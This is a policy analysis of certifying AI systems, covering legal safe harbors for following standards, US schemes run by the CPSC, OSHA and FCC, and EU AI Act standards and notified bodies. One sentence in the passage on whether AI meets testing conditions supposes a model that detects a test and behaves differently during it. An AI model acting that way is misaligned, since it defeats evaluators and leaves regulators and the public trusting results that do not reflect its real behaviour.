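A legal defense for following a standard looks like a worse trade when AI physically injures people. Ohio's rule on financial losses would not block their claims, and they could hope to recover much more of what they lost. The standard would have to prevent a large share of injuries to make up for the compensation victims would lose, and nobody has measured how many ISO/IEC 42001 prevents. Many leading developers already hold the certificate without any legal reward, so a defense based on it would deprive their victims of compensation while changing little about how those companies behave.

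Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, made a related objection when he vetoed a data breach bill in 2024. He wrote that protecting companies for "only substantially complying" with minimum standards would encourage them to do the minimum, according to the law firm Radey (2024). The bill's sponsor, Mike Giallombardo, replied in Florida Trend's *Liability Protection* that full compliance "is nearly impossible" because the standards change so often. Both are probably right, since a defense that requires full compliance would protect almost no companies, while one that accepts much less gives them no legal reason to take precautions that the standard omits.

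Legislators could improve the defense by limiting it to companies with a current certificate, so that someone checks compliance before the harm rather than years later in court. For AI, the certificate would have to cover the version of the model that caused the injury, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not. Victims would still bear the losses from a certifier's mistakes.

A rebuttable presumption deals with those mistakes if it is stronger than the one in California's May 2025 draft and weaker than the one in Ohio's HB 628. A sensible middle course would require the victim to prove carelessness by the ordinary standard of proof, with the certificate as evidence, but that is close to the law without any presumption.

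Excluding reckless conduct from the defense puts almost no burden on careful companies, and Connecticut's law shows that the exclusion is easy to write. But it leaves out a lot of careless conduct. A jury might find the California chatbot company careless, but not reckless, for putting off the Spanish-language testing that its auditor recommended. Utah's rule fits this case better because it denies the defense to a company that knew of a threat and failed to take known steps in reasonable time. However, Utah does not count a risk assessment as notice of a threat. This exception encourages companies to look for problems, but it could also let the chatbot company keep its defense after ignoring what the auditor found. A legislature could keep that encouragement and still penalize delay by treating an auditor's finding as notice once the company has had, say, 90 days to fix the problem.

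## Consumer and workplace products in the United States

Two federal agencies have relied on private safety standards and private checkers for decades. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household goods from toys to lawnmowers, must rely on a voluntary standard for a hazard if the standard addresses it adequately. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) keeps a list of private laboratories that may certify equipment for use at work. This list is the closest American equivalent of a register of independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has been trying since 2023 to start a similar scheme for the security of smart devices.

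| Scheme | Who writes the test standard | Who approves the checker | Who has to use one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's products | Mostly private bodies and the CPSC | The CPSC | Manufacturers and importers |
| Workplace equipment | Private standards bodies | OSHA | Employers, who must buy certified equipment |
| Cyber Trust Mark for smart devices | A private lead administrator proposes, the FCC adopts | The FCC | Nobody |
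| California's IVOs | Each IVO proposes its own methods | The Government Operations Agency | Nobody |

### When the CPSC must rely on a voluntary standard

In 1981, Congress added the duty to rely on private standards. Under chapter 47 of title 15 of the U.S. Code (2022), the CPSC may not write its own standard if compliance with a voluntary one would "eliminate or adequately reduce" the risk of injury and "substantial compliance" is likely. The first test is about the quality of the standard, and the second is about how many products meet it.

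Suppose faulty space heaters would start 100 house fires a year without a safety standard. If a private standard prevents 80 percent of fires in the heaters that meet it, and 95 percent of heaters do, it prevents about 76 fires. The CPSC probably could not write its own rule. If only 30 percent of heaters met the standard, it would prevent 24 fires, and the CPSC could write a rule because compliance was poor. If every heater met a standard that prevented only 20 percent of fires, the CPSC could write a rule because the standard was weak. The statute sets no percentage for effectiveness or compliance, so the agency has to argue each case.

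If the CPSC is already working on a rule when it finds that a voluntary standard passes both tests, it must stop that work and publish a notice saying that it will rely on the standard. The standard must already exist, so an industry cannot stop a rule by promising to write a standard.

This kind of reliance gives the standard some legal force. The U.S. Code requires a manufacturer, distributor or retailer that learns that a product fails the standard to report it immediately. But a CPSC regulation limits this duty to standards for which the agency formally ended a rulemaking or withdrew a rule, and most voluntary standards for household goods do not qualify.

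The CPSC must also monitor compliance with the standards it relies on. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reviewed the system in 2012, the CPSC had a limited part in writing those standards. GAO recommended that it consider a more active role in the standards committees, and the CPSC agreed.

### Furniture tip-overs

A small child can tip over a dresser by pulling out its drawers and climbing them. ASTM International, a private standards body, published a voluntary standard on dresser stability in 2000. For many years, its main test was to put a 50-pound weight on one open drawer of an otherwise empty dresser on a hard floor. In a bedroom, a dresser may stand on carpet with several full drawers open, and a climbing child pulls harder on a drawer than a stationary weight does.

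The CPSC's staff had evidence on both statutory tests. They counted nearly 200 children killed by falling dressers and similar furniture since 2000. When they tested dressers in 2018, about nine in ten met the ASTM standard. Compliance was high, but the standard was too weak. The CPSC published its own rule in November 2022.

That rule never took effect. In December 2022 the president signed the Stop Tip-overs of Unstable, Risky Dressers on Youth Act (STURDY). It called for repeatable tests that simulate children of up to 60 pounds and account for carpets, full drawers, several open drawers and the force of movement. The CPSC could develop a new standard or adopt a private one that met these requirements.

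ASTM approved a revised standard, F2057-23, on February 1, 2023. In April, CPSC's commissioners voted 3–1 that it satisfied STURDY, and CPSC's *Safety Standard for Clothing Storage Units* (2023) incorporated it by reference in place of the agency's own rule. The standard is mandatory for dressers made after September 1, 2023. CPSC's guide for manufacturers, *Clothing Storage Units*, explains that the mandatory version is the latest one CPSC has accepted, so ASTM cannot loosen the legal requirement on its own.

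CPSC staff had worked on the standard with manufacturers, retailers and consumer groups for more than five years before ASTM approved the revision. The approval came within weeks of a law that would otherwise have imposed a government standard. The technical work may already have been finished, but the timing suggests that private committees move faster when a regulator can act without them. No California agency has that power over IVOs' methods, apart from refusing to designate an applicant.

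### Window-blind cords

A hanging cord on a window blind can strangle a young child. In 2018 the industry's voluntary standard removed the most dangerous cords from stock blinds, which shops sell ready-made, but not from custom ones. Public Citizen, a consumer group that took CPSC's side in court, says in *Window Covering Manufacturers Ass'n v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* that the cords on custom blinds were just as dangerous. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Operating Cords on Custom Window Coverings* (November 2022) extended the requirements for stock blinds to custom ones, to protect children aged eight and under.

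The manufacturers' association (WCMA) sued almost immediately. In *U.S. Court of Appeals Vacates Consumer Product Safety Commission Rule*, the association argues that its standard had greatly reduced accidents and that the CPSC itself acknowledged substantial compliance. Both points could be true and still not be enough under the statute, because any dangerous cord the standard allows would remain even with perfect compliance.

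A federal appeals court suspended the rule in January 2023 and struck it down that September. Product Safety Letter's *Court Vacates CPSC Rule on Custom Window Coverings over Process* (2023) reports that the judges accepted the CPSC's analysis of the industry's 2018 standard, and Public Citizen's *DC Circuit Vacates CPSC Rule on Window Covering Cords* adds that they rejected a claim that the agency had ignored later revisions. But the judges faulted the agency's procedure. The CPSC had not disclosed some of the accident data behind its cost-benefit analysis, partly to protect people's privacy, so the manufacturers could not comment on it properly. The court also found the compliance date arbitrary.

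Custom blinds were left to the industry's own standard. The association had revised it in 2022 to eliminate free-hanging operating cords from custom blinds too, effective June 2024. The manufacturers had accepted much of the CPSC's aim, but on a slower timetable. The Consumer Federation of America reports that a two-year-old died in July 2023, while the rule was suspended. The rule might not have saved that child, because it would not have removed blinds that people already owned.

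The case suggests that an agency that wanted to overrule a private AI standard would have to show why the standard was inadequate, using incident records that it could publish. Many of those records would belong to AI companies, which might have stronger reasons than makers of window blinds to keep them secret.

### Compulsory tests for children's products

After a wave of recalls of toys with lead paint in 2007, Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which stopped manufacturers from relying only on their own tests of children's products. If a federal children's safety rule applies to a product meant mainly for children aged 12 or under, the manufacturer or importer must send samples to an outside laboratory that the CPSC has accepted, and then issue a certificate based on the results. The act also made ASTM's voluntary toy standard mandatory.

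The CPSC leaves most of the accreditation to private bodies. A laboratory first gets one of them to confirm that it meets ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, and the CPSC then accepts it for particular tests. A manufacturer's own laboratory can qualify too, but only if the CPSC finds that it would protect consumers at least as well as an independent one. Such a laboratory must have safeguards against pressure from its owner and tell the CPSC about any attempt to influence a result.

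Manufacturers choose and pay these laboratories, just as AI developers would choose and pay IVOs. The CPSC can repeat a laboratory's tests, which gives some protection against leniency. For example, the material in a child's toy generally may not contain more than 100 parts per million of lead. If a laboratory reports 80 and the CPSC buys the same toy and measures 400, that is a reason to question the laboratory's work. Auditors can honestly disagree much more about an AI developer's management, so it's harder to show that one of them was lenient.

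### OSHA's list of laboratories

Fire insurers provided the first funding for Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the best-known American product tester. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, went to Chicago in 1893 to inspect wiring at the World's Fair for them, and opened the laboratory the next year. Insurers paid when buildings burned, so they had a good reason to want strict tests. Manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' funding.

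UL became so dominant that some early OSHA rules required or implied that only UL or Factory Mutual, another insurance-backed tester, could certify equipment. Other laboratories objected that this cost them business, according to a 1999 OSHA directive. In 1988 OSHA replaced the two names with a procedure by which any competent laboratory could become a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory (NRTL). It recognized the first in 1989, and by 2020 there were 19, according to *Testing and Certification in North America* (2020), a blog post by Intertek, which is one of them.

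OSHA requires employers to use NRTL-certified versions of many types of workplace equipment, especially electrical equipment. A company that makes industrial fans can legally skip certification, but it will then have trouble selling them to factories. SB 813 creates no comparable demand for IVOs.

#### How a laboratory gets on the list

The procedure is in eCFR's *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations:

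1. The laboratory applies for recognition for particular products, and has to prove that it qualifies.
2. OSHA reviews the application and, where necessary, sends technical experts to inspect the laboratory.
3. If the staff find that it falls short, they tell it why. It can revise its application once or ask for a decision on the original.
4. OSHA publishes a preliminary finding, and the public has at least 30 days to comment.
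5. OSHA makes a final decision. Recognition lasts five years and covers only the products and standards that OSHA has approved.

Laboratories pay fees that cover the full cost of reviewing and auditing them. After its first renewal, a laboratory can stay in the program by certifying that it still complies.

#### Private test standards

OSHA limits which test standards a laboratory can use, but does not write them. A standard normally has to provide an adequate level of safety, stay up to date with national codes, and come from a process that considered the views of industry, users, consumers and government. OSHA also accepts certain ASTM standards and standards that the American National Standards Institute has designated for product safety. OSHA must judge whether any other standard provides enough safety before a laboratory can use it.

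UL writes many of the standards in use, and its competitors certify products against them. A fan maker that dislikes UL's prices can go to another laboratory, but it will usually face the same test. Under the licensing bills in Ohio and Minnesota, by contrast, each IVO would set its own targets.

A laboratory may revise a test or its pass mark if it notifies OSHA, certifies that the new version is at least as effective, and supplies supporting data. If OSHA decides that the new version is less protective, it withdraws recognition for that part of the laboratory's work, and the laboratory must tell the affected manufacturers.

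#### Independence and factory inspections

The regulation requires an NRTL to be "completely independent" of the manufacturers and vendors whose equipment it tests, and of the employers who must use certified equipment. OSHA has found this hard to apply literally. It initially found that one laboratory, Curtis-Straus, was not independent, but renewed its recognition in April 2014 (*Curtis-Straus LLC*, 2014). OSHA's *NRTL Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines* (2019) reinterpreted the requirement, so that a laboratory now has to show that it can identify, eliminate and control risks to its impartiality. California's agency will face a similar question about how much conflict of interest to tolerate in an IVO.

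The laboratory need not do all the testing itself. OSHA's *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Clarification of the Types of Programs and Procedures* (1995) covered programs in which a laboratory certifies a product using test data that it audits but does not produce. The 2019 directive canceled that notice but kept the practice, and a laboratory may even accept test data from organizations that are not independent. An IVO could similarly check a developer's tests of its own model, although it would need enough access and skill to notice flawed tests.

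After certifying a product, a laboratory must inspect production at the factory and check how companies are using its mark in the field. Without these checks, a manufacturer could switch to thinner wire insulation in a certified industrial fan to save money, and keep putting the mark on fans that could overheat. Since October 2020, the factory inspections have had to be unannounced, according to *OSHA mandates unannounced audits* (2020), a notice from FM Approvals, another recognized laboratory. The AI equivalent would be a surprise check that the model customers are using is the one the IVO tested, which SB 813 does not require.

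#### Losing recognition

OSHA also audits the laboratories and can revoke recognition if a laboratory no longer meets the requirements, does not properly perform the testing it is recognized for, or misrepresents itself. The laboratory gets a chance to fix the problem or ask for a hearing. ISHN's *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2008) reports that OSHA revoked Applied Research Laboratories' recognition after finding deficiencies in its testing and certification.

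The threat of revocation is more credible because OSHA recognizes 19 laboratories, so it can drop a bad one and manufacturers can go elsewhere. OSHA can also revoke recognition because of a laboratory's conduct, without waiting for a worker to be hurt. California's final law takes the same approach.

The program has also largely solved the problem of overlapping state recognition, which the state AI bills ignore. Some states run their own workplace safety programs and may recognize laboratories themselves. Under the 2019 directive, they must accept certificates from federally recognized laboratories wherever state and federal requirements are the same, and a state's own recognition is valid only in that state. A fan maker therefore seldom needs a second certificate, and a lenient state cannot lower the standard for the others. This arrangement depends on an existing federal list of laboratories,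 and Ohio and Minnesota would have no such list to defer to unless Congress created one.

### The Cyber Trust Mark

The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for connected consumer devices, such as baby monitors and smart locks, that meet a security standard. The Biden administration announced it in July 2023, and the FCC adopted its framework in March 2024. More than two and a half years later, nobody can yet apply for the label.

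The FCC owns the mark, but private companies called cybersecurity label administrators will decide which devices can carry it, based on laboratory tests. One of them, the lead administrator, also recommends the security standards and test procedures, so it can help write the tests and then compete with the other administrators to certify products against them. The FCC does not pay the administrators, which share the lead administrator's costs and recover their own through fees charged to manufacturers.

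The FCC chose UL Solutions, the commercial company that grew out of Underwriters Laboratories, as lead administrator in December 2024. In June 2025, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, the FCC paused the program to investigate UL's ties to China. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Seeking More Cyber Trust Mark Administrators* (2026) reports that the concerns were UL's joint venture with a Chinese firm and its testing sites in China. Anna Gomez, the only Democratic commissioner, thought the FCC could easily have dealt with them. Nextgov's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026) reports that Anne Neuberger, a former Biden security adviser, suggested requiring UL to test only outside China.

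UL resigned on December 19, 2025. In its letter, UL said it had delivered many of the foundations of the role and mentioned unspecified "other considerations." The law firm Wiley, in Legal 500's *FCC Moves To Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026), attributes the departure partly to Carr's concerns. In April 2026 the FCC replaced UL with the ioXt Alliance, a nonprofit that certifies connected devices.

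The FCC has conditionally approved more than a dozen administrators since 2024, though one, the wireless industry's CTIA Certification, has withdrawn. None can approve a label yet. According to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026), the FCC must first adopt the security standards and arrange for accreditation bodies to assess administrators against them. Each administrator must then obtain accreditation to ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for product certifiers, have a plan for managing its own security risks, and sign an agreement on using the mark.

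The program started moving again in the autumn. On October 26, 2026, ioXt released proposed security standards and tests, on which the FCC plans to seek comments separately. In a notice published on November 23, the FCC asks for comments on the label's design, renewals, complaints, checks on products already on sale, and what to do when an administrator withdraws or loses its authority (Geller, 2026, *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*). The FCC proposes that manufacturers renew each certification every three years, and wants administrators to test samples from the market. Olivia Trusty, the commissioner in charge, hopes to see labels on products in 2027, which is ambitious given how many steps are left.

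Manufacturers will get no legal protection for using the U.S. Cyber Trust Mark, because the FCC declined to create a safe harbor. If a labeled product is hacked, plaintiffs might cite the label as a promise of security. The mark's value will depend mostly on whether shoppers look for it, which nobody can test until products carry it.

UL's departure shows that a government may object to a certifier for reasons unrelated to the quality of its tests. The FCC has gone much further in its separate, compulsory program for authorizing radio equipment. In October 2026 it decided to recognize only laboratories in the United States and in economies that have reciprocal agreements with it. Legal 500's *FCC Further Restricts Foreign Participation In Equipment Authorization Program* (2026) reports that 82.3 percent of this testing is currently done in China. The FCC gave the industry until December 2028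 to adapt. A state with only a few IVOs could lose one as suddenly as the FCC lost UL, for instance because of a foreign investor, and would have far fewer replacements.

### Do AI systems meet the same conditions?

The CPSC and OSHA schemes work as well as they do because people can count the injuries, the products change slowly and the tests are repeatable. AI systems meet the first condition only for common harms. Deaths and test results showed the CPSC that a widely followed dresser standard was too weak, and similar figures could expose a weak standard for medical chatbots, but there are no injury figures for catastrophes that have not happened. Developers also change models far more often than manufacturers redesign fans, and although a certifier could retest every version, that would be expensive. Repeatability is the hardest condition to meet. Two laboratories should find roughly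 the same amount of lead in a toy, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. Testers can reduce that problem by asking the question a thousand times, but they have no equally good remedy for a model that detects a test and behaves differently during it.

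## European product law and the AI Act

The European Union regulates AI systems with a method it developed for toys, machines and elevators. Legislators set broad requirements, private committees turn them into technical standards, and authorities must presume that a maker who follows the standards has obeyed the law. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives private standards more legal force than California does, but it leaves most of the checking to the makers. By December 2026 the committees had finished only one of the standards the act relies on.

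### From essential requirements to the CE mark

Until the mid-1980s, European legislators tried to write technical details into product laws and often spent years agreeing on them. Since 1985 they have limited these laws to "essential requirements" and left the details to harmonized standards, as the European Commission, the EU's executive, explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. A harmonized standard is one written at the Commission's request by CEN, CENELEC (electrical goods) or ETSI (telecommunications), the three recognized European standards bodies.

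For a toy meant for children under three, the method works like this:

1. The law requires that the toy have no parts a child could choke on.
2. The Commission asks CEN for a standard.
3. A committee of experts, sent by national standards bodies, writes a test. Any part that comes off must not fit entirely inside a small cylinder of a fixed size.
4. The Commission compares the standard with the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.
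5. The toymaker tests its toy, keeps a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. It can then sell the toy throughout the EU.

The standard gains its legal effect at step 4. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes this "presumption of conformity" as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities. An inspector can still order the toy off the shelves, but must show that it breaks the law. Member states and the European Parliament can also object to the standard, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference to it.

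The presumption doesn't protect makers from every lawsuit. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued a supplier over crushed stone that swelled under the floors of a youth center. The EU's Court of Justice held that the presumption in construction law did not decide whether the stone was good enough under the sales contract. European victims therefore give up much less than victims of data theft at a company that qualifies for Ohio's defense.

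### When a maker needs a notified body

A notified body is a private certifier that a member state appoints to assess products under a particular EU law. The state checks the body's competence and independence, often through accreditation, and notifies the Commission. The product's maker usually chooses the body and pays it. A certificate from a body in one member state is valid throughout the EU, whereas none of the American state bills on AI certifiers provides for recognition in other states.

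Each product law sets out when a maker needs a notified body. A toymaker can assess its own toy if harmonized standards cover all the relevant hazards and it follows them. Otherwise, it must send the toy to a notified body. Makers of high-risk medical devices, such as breast implants, need a notified body whatever standards they follow. Standards for toys are therefore voluntary, but a maker that doesn't follow them must pay a fee and faces some delay.

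### Who checks a high-risk AI system

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. The others are systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice.

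Four articles adapt the product method to these systems. Article 40 creates the presumption for makers who follow harmonized standards. Article 41 lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards are missing or inadequate. Article 42 adds narrower presumptions, such as one for systems that meet the EU's cybersecurity law. Article 43 determines who does the assessment.

| System | Who assesses it before sale | What following harmonized standards changes |
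|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | A notified body, unless the maker follows standards that cover all the requirements | The maker may assess the system itself |
| The other seven areas in Annex III | The maker | The maker gains the presumption |
| AI that keeps a regulated product safe | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | The maker may keep an option to assess the product itself, if that law offers one |

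A recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, confirms that biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that currently involve notified bodies. Makers therefore assess their own systems in the other seven of the annex's eight areas. Legislators explained in the original act that professional certifiers had experience of product safety but not of these other risks, so outside assessment should be limited at least at first.

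Once the duties apply, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs, allow human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy. The company reviews its own quality management system and technical documents, signs the declaration, applies the CE mark and registers the software in an EU database. No outsider has to check the software before sale. A national authority can later demand the documents and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. But if the software unfairly marks down women who have taken career breaks, the authority may never hear about it, because a rejected applicant can't see how the software ranked everyone else.

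Biometric systems face a stricter rule. Until there are standards covering all the requirements, the maker of a face recognition system must have it assessed by a notified body. Once those standards are finished, a maker that follows them can skip that assessment. For systems meant for police and migration authorities, a public authority does the outside assessment instead.

The 2026 amendments make the Commission's AI Office responsible for any required outside assessment of certain AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission passes the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and can withdraw the job at once if the body does it badly. The developer still pays the notified body directly but no longer hires it. In November 2026, California's agency asked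 legislators to consider a similar arrangement, in which officials would assign evaluators. The European version will cover few systems, so it may take years to learn whether it makes certifiers stricter.

### One finished standard

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, due in April 2025. The Commission then replaced the request. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new deadline as August 2025, while slides from the Council of the EU give it as August 2026. The committee missed both dates.

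Drafting the standards was hard, and there was little existing material to draw on. The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail in the requirements and with how the standards fitted together. It also ruled out adopting ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management, which would have saved time, because "risk" means something different in that standard than in the AI Act.

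In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC gave six delayed drafts to a small group of experts and shortened their procedure. Normally, national members comment on a draft during an "enquiry" and later hold a formal vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft can now be published without the formal vote if the enquiry is positive, and the committee will deal with any comments in the next version. If a trade union spots a serious gap in the draft on human oversight, the text could still be published with the gap in it. The two bodies called the change exceptional and temporary.

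The first standard was EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026, and the Commission published its reference on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). A maker that follows it is presumed to comply only with Article 17, the act's rule on quality management, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The company selling recruitment software would therefore have its procedures presumed adequate, but would still have to show by other means that its data and accuracy were adequate.

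One item on the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards is that requirements should concern the product, not the company that makes it. EN 18286 could hardly have met that test, because it covers Article 17, which is about the company. As a result, the finished standard covers the part of the act furthest from what the software does to applicants.

The other standards are in draft. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18229-1* (2026), which covers logging, went out for enquiry in May 2026. The catalog lists May 30, 2027 as the expected publication date for the logging standard. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to the Official Journal. At that pace, the logging standard would gain legal effect around the end of August 2027, about three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

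### Postponing the duties

Those duties were originally due to start in August 2026. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators attributed the delay to the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension. Fixed dates are probably the better choice, since a link would have let a private committee, with industry members who benefit from delay, decide when a public law took effect. However, some duties may start without a standard, leaving each company to work out for itself what "appropriate"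 accuracy means.

The delay also exempts some systems for longer than it appears to. If the company releases its recruitment software before December 2, 2027, the act's high-risk duties won't apply to that software until the company significantly changes its design. The postponement gave sellers 16 more months to release systems on these terms. Companies that often redesign their software will lose the exemption fairly soon, but one that sells an old, stable program could keep it for years. (Makers of systems for public authorities must comply eventually in any case.)

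The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo objects from the other direction, arguing in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments only bought time. Whether or not the requirements are too heavy, Raposo is right about the amendments, because a later date does not make a vague requirement clearer.

The Commission could have written common specifications instead of waiting for the standards. A maker that followed them would have the same presumption, and one that didn't would have to show that its own solution was at least as good. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to write any, though it might issue guidance, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The American dresser standard suggests that private committees move faster when a government can impose a substitute, but the Commission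 has told the committee it doesn't intend to use that power yet. It has a reason to hold off, since it would need many of the experts who are already working on the standards.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Models such as GPT and Claude can do many different jobs, so the AI Act gives their developers separate duties, which began in August 2025. The Commission has not yet asked for harmonized standards on these duties, but developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice instead. Independent experts led the drafting, with comments from around a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups. They published the code on July 10, 2025, less than a year after they started, and the Commission and a board of member states' representatives judged it adequate within about three weeks.

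The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most powerful models, which the act treats as posing "systemic risk". They must write a safety framework, test their models and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers one of the chapter's commitments, under which developers must assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance. Developers must also give the people in these jobs enough money, staff, information and computing power.

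Developers must have independent evaluators test a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a lot because evaluators are scarce. Developers also set their own thresholds for unacceptable risk, as they do under the Illinois law, although the Commission can object.

Until a harmonized standard exists, a signatory may use the code to show that it meets its duties. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and may take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way, and can expect more questions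 from the Commission.

Signing a code doesn't earn a developer a presumption of conformity. Suppose the Commission thinks a developer's tests for biological weapons risk are too weak. If the developer had followed a harmonized standard for such tests, the Commission would have to prove that the tests fell short of the law. A signatory can cite the code, but that doesn't shift the burden of proof to the Commission. The 2026 amendments also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal implementing act, on the ground that codes have "limited legal effect" and don't need one.

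OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta's refusal had little immediate consequence, because the Commission could not fine anyone for another year.

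The code was ready far sooner than the standards, partly because its drafters did not need national standards bodies to agree. It also left developers more room to choose their own tests and limits. Because AI changes so fast, an early text that the Commission can have revised may be more useful than a precise one that arrives late, but only if the AI Office has enough skilled staff to judge developers' choices.

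### The PIP breast implants

The best-known failure of a notified body involved breast implants. In March 2010 French inspectors found that the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had PIP implants. The implants carried the CE mark because TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system and design. A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013. Because PIP had gone bankrupt, many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland.

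The medical devices law of the time required the notified body to assess the manufacturer's quality system, examine the implant's design file and inspect the company periodically. The notified body could also make surprise visits and test products, but didn't have to. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested.

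Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed in 2012, sought €40,000 in compensation. German judges referred her case to the Court of Justice, which ruled in *Schmitt* (2017) that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But if it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, it must take all necessary steps to fulfill its duties. The court also held that the law was meant to protect patients, but left each country to decide whether patients could claim compensation from a careless notified body.

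If a factory sells enough implants in a year to use 30 tons of approved gel but buys only five tons, anyone who compares its sales with its purchases will see that something is wrong. Under *Schmitt*, the notified body needn't make that comparison until something else arouses its suspicion. A certifier that checks very little will therefore seldom find the evidence that would oblige it to check more.

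Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, although in 2020 it accepted that a notified body could in principle owe patients compensation. French courts were more favorable to women with the same implants, certified by the same company. In October 2018 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned an appeal ruling that had cleared TÜV Rheinland, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that the certifier had been negligent.

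The EU reformed its medical devices law in 2017, and notified bodies must now make a surprise visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years. The AI Act requires periodic audits and lets notified bodies run extra tests, but it doesn't require surprise visits. A dishonest developer could show its auditors one version of a face recognition system and sell another, much as PIP did with its gel. The act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, so there may be money for victims, but national law decides whether victims can claim it. In the United States, the federal draft bill of June 2026 would have barred victims from suing licensed verifiers.

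### Who can read the rules

European standards bodies sell copies of their standards, including those that EU laws rely on. In 2018 two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonized standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the copyright owners' commercial interests. The Court of Justice ruled for the nonprofits in March 2024 (C-588/21 P). It held that harmonized standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public interest in reading the law outweighed those commercial interests. It did not decide whether harmonized standards can be protected by copyright.

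In the United States, three standards bodies sued Public.Resource.Org for posting standards that governments had incorporated into law. A federal appeals court in Washington, DC held in 2023 that this free, noncommercial posting was fair use, but left the copyrights in place.

Selling standards helps to pay for writing them, so if the EU ruling lets everyone read them for free, either governments or the companies on the drafting committees will have to pay more. Public funding seems better where a standard has legal force, since the companies already have plenty of influence over the text.

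The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, but says a standard becomes part of the law only when the Official Journal publishes its reference. By that reasoning, EN 18286 became part of the law in October 2026, but the drafts on risk management and logging have not yet done so. The Commission has used the same argument to defend the secrecy of JTC 21's minutes and agendas. The Commission also says it holds no documents showing who employs the committee's members.

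Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about secrecy in JTC 21. It said that big technology companies dominated the committee, and it wanted the experts' affiliations, consultants' clients and working documents made public. The Commission replied that industry expertise was essential, and cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. Outsiders cannot check that figure, and "independents" might include consultants who work for technology companies. But publishing the minutes might make experts less willing to speak freely.

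The European Ombudsman closed the case on November 25, 2026. Its *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration, because the Commission reviews the standards before approving them, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open. The Commission's review is a real but limited safeguard, because the Commission says it can't interfere in technical content that meets the legal requirements.

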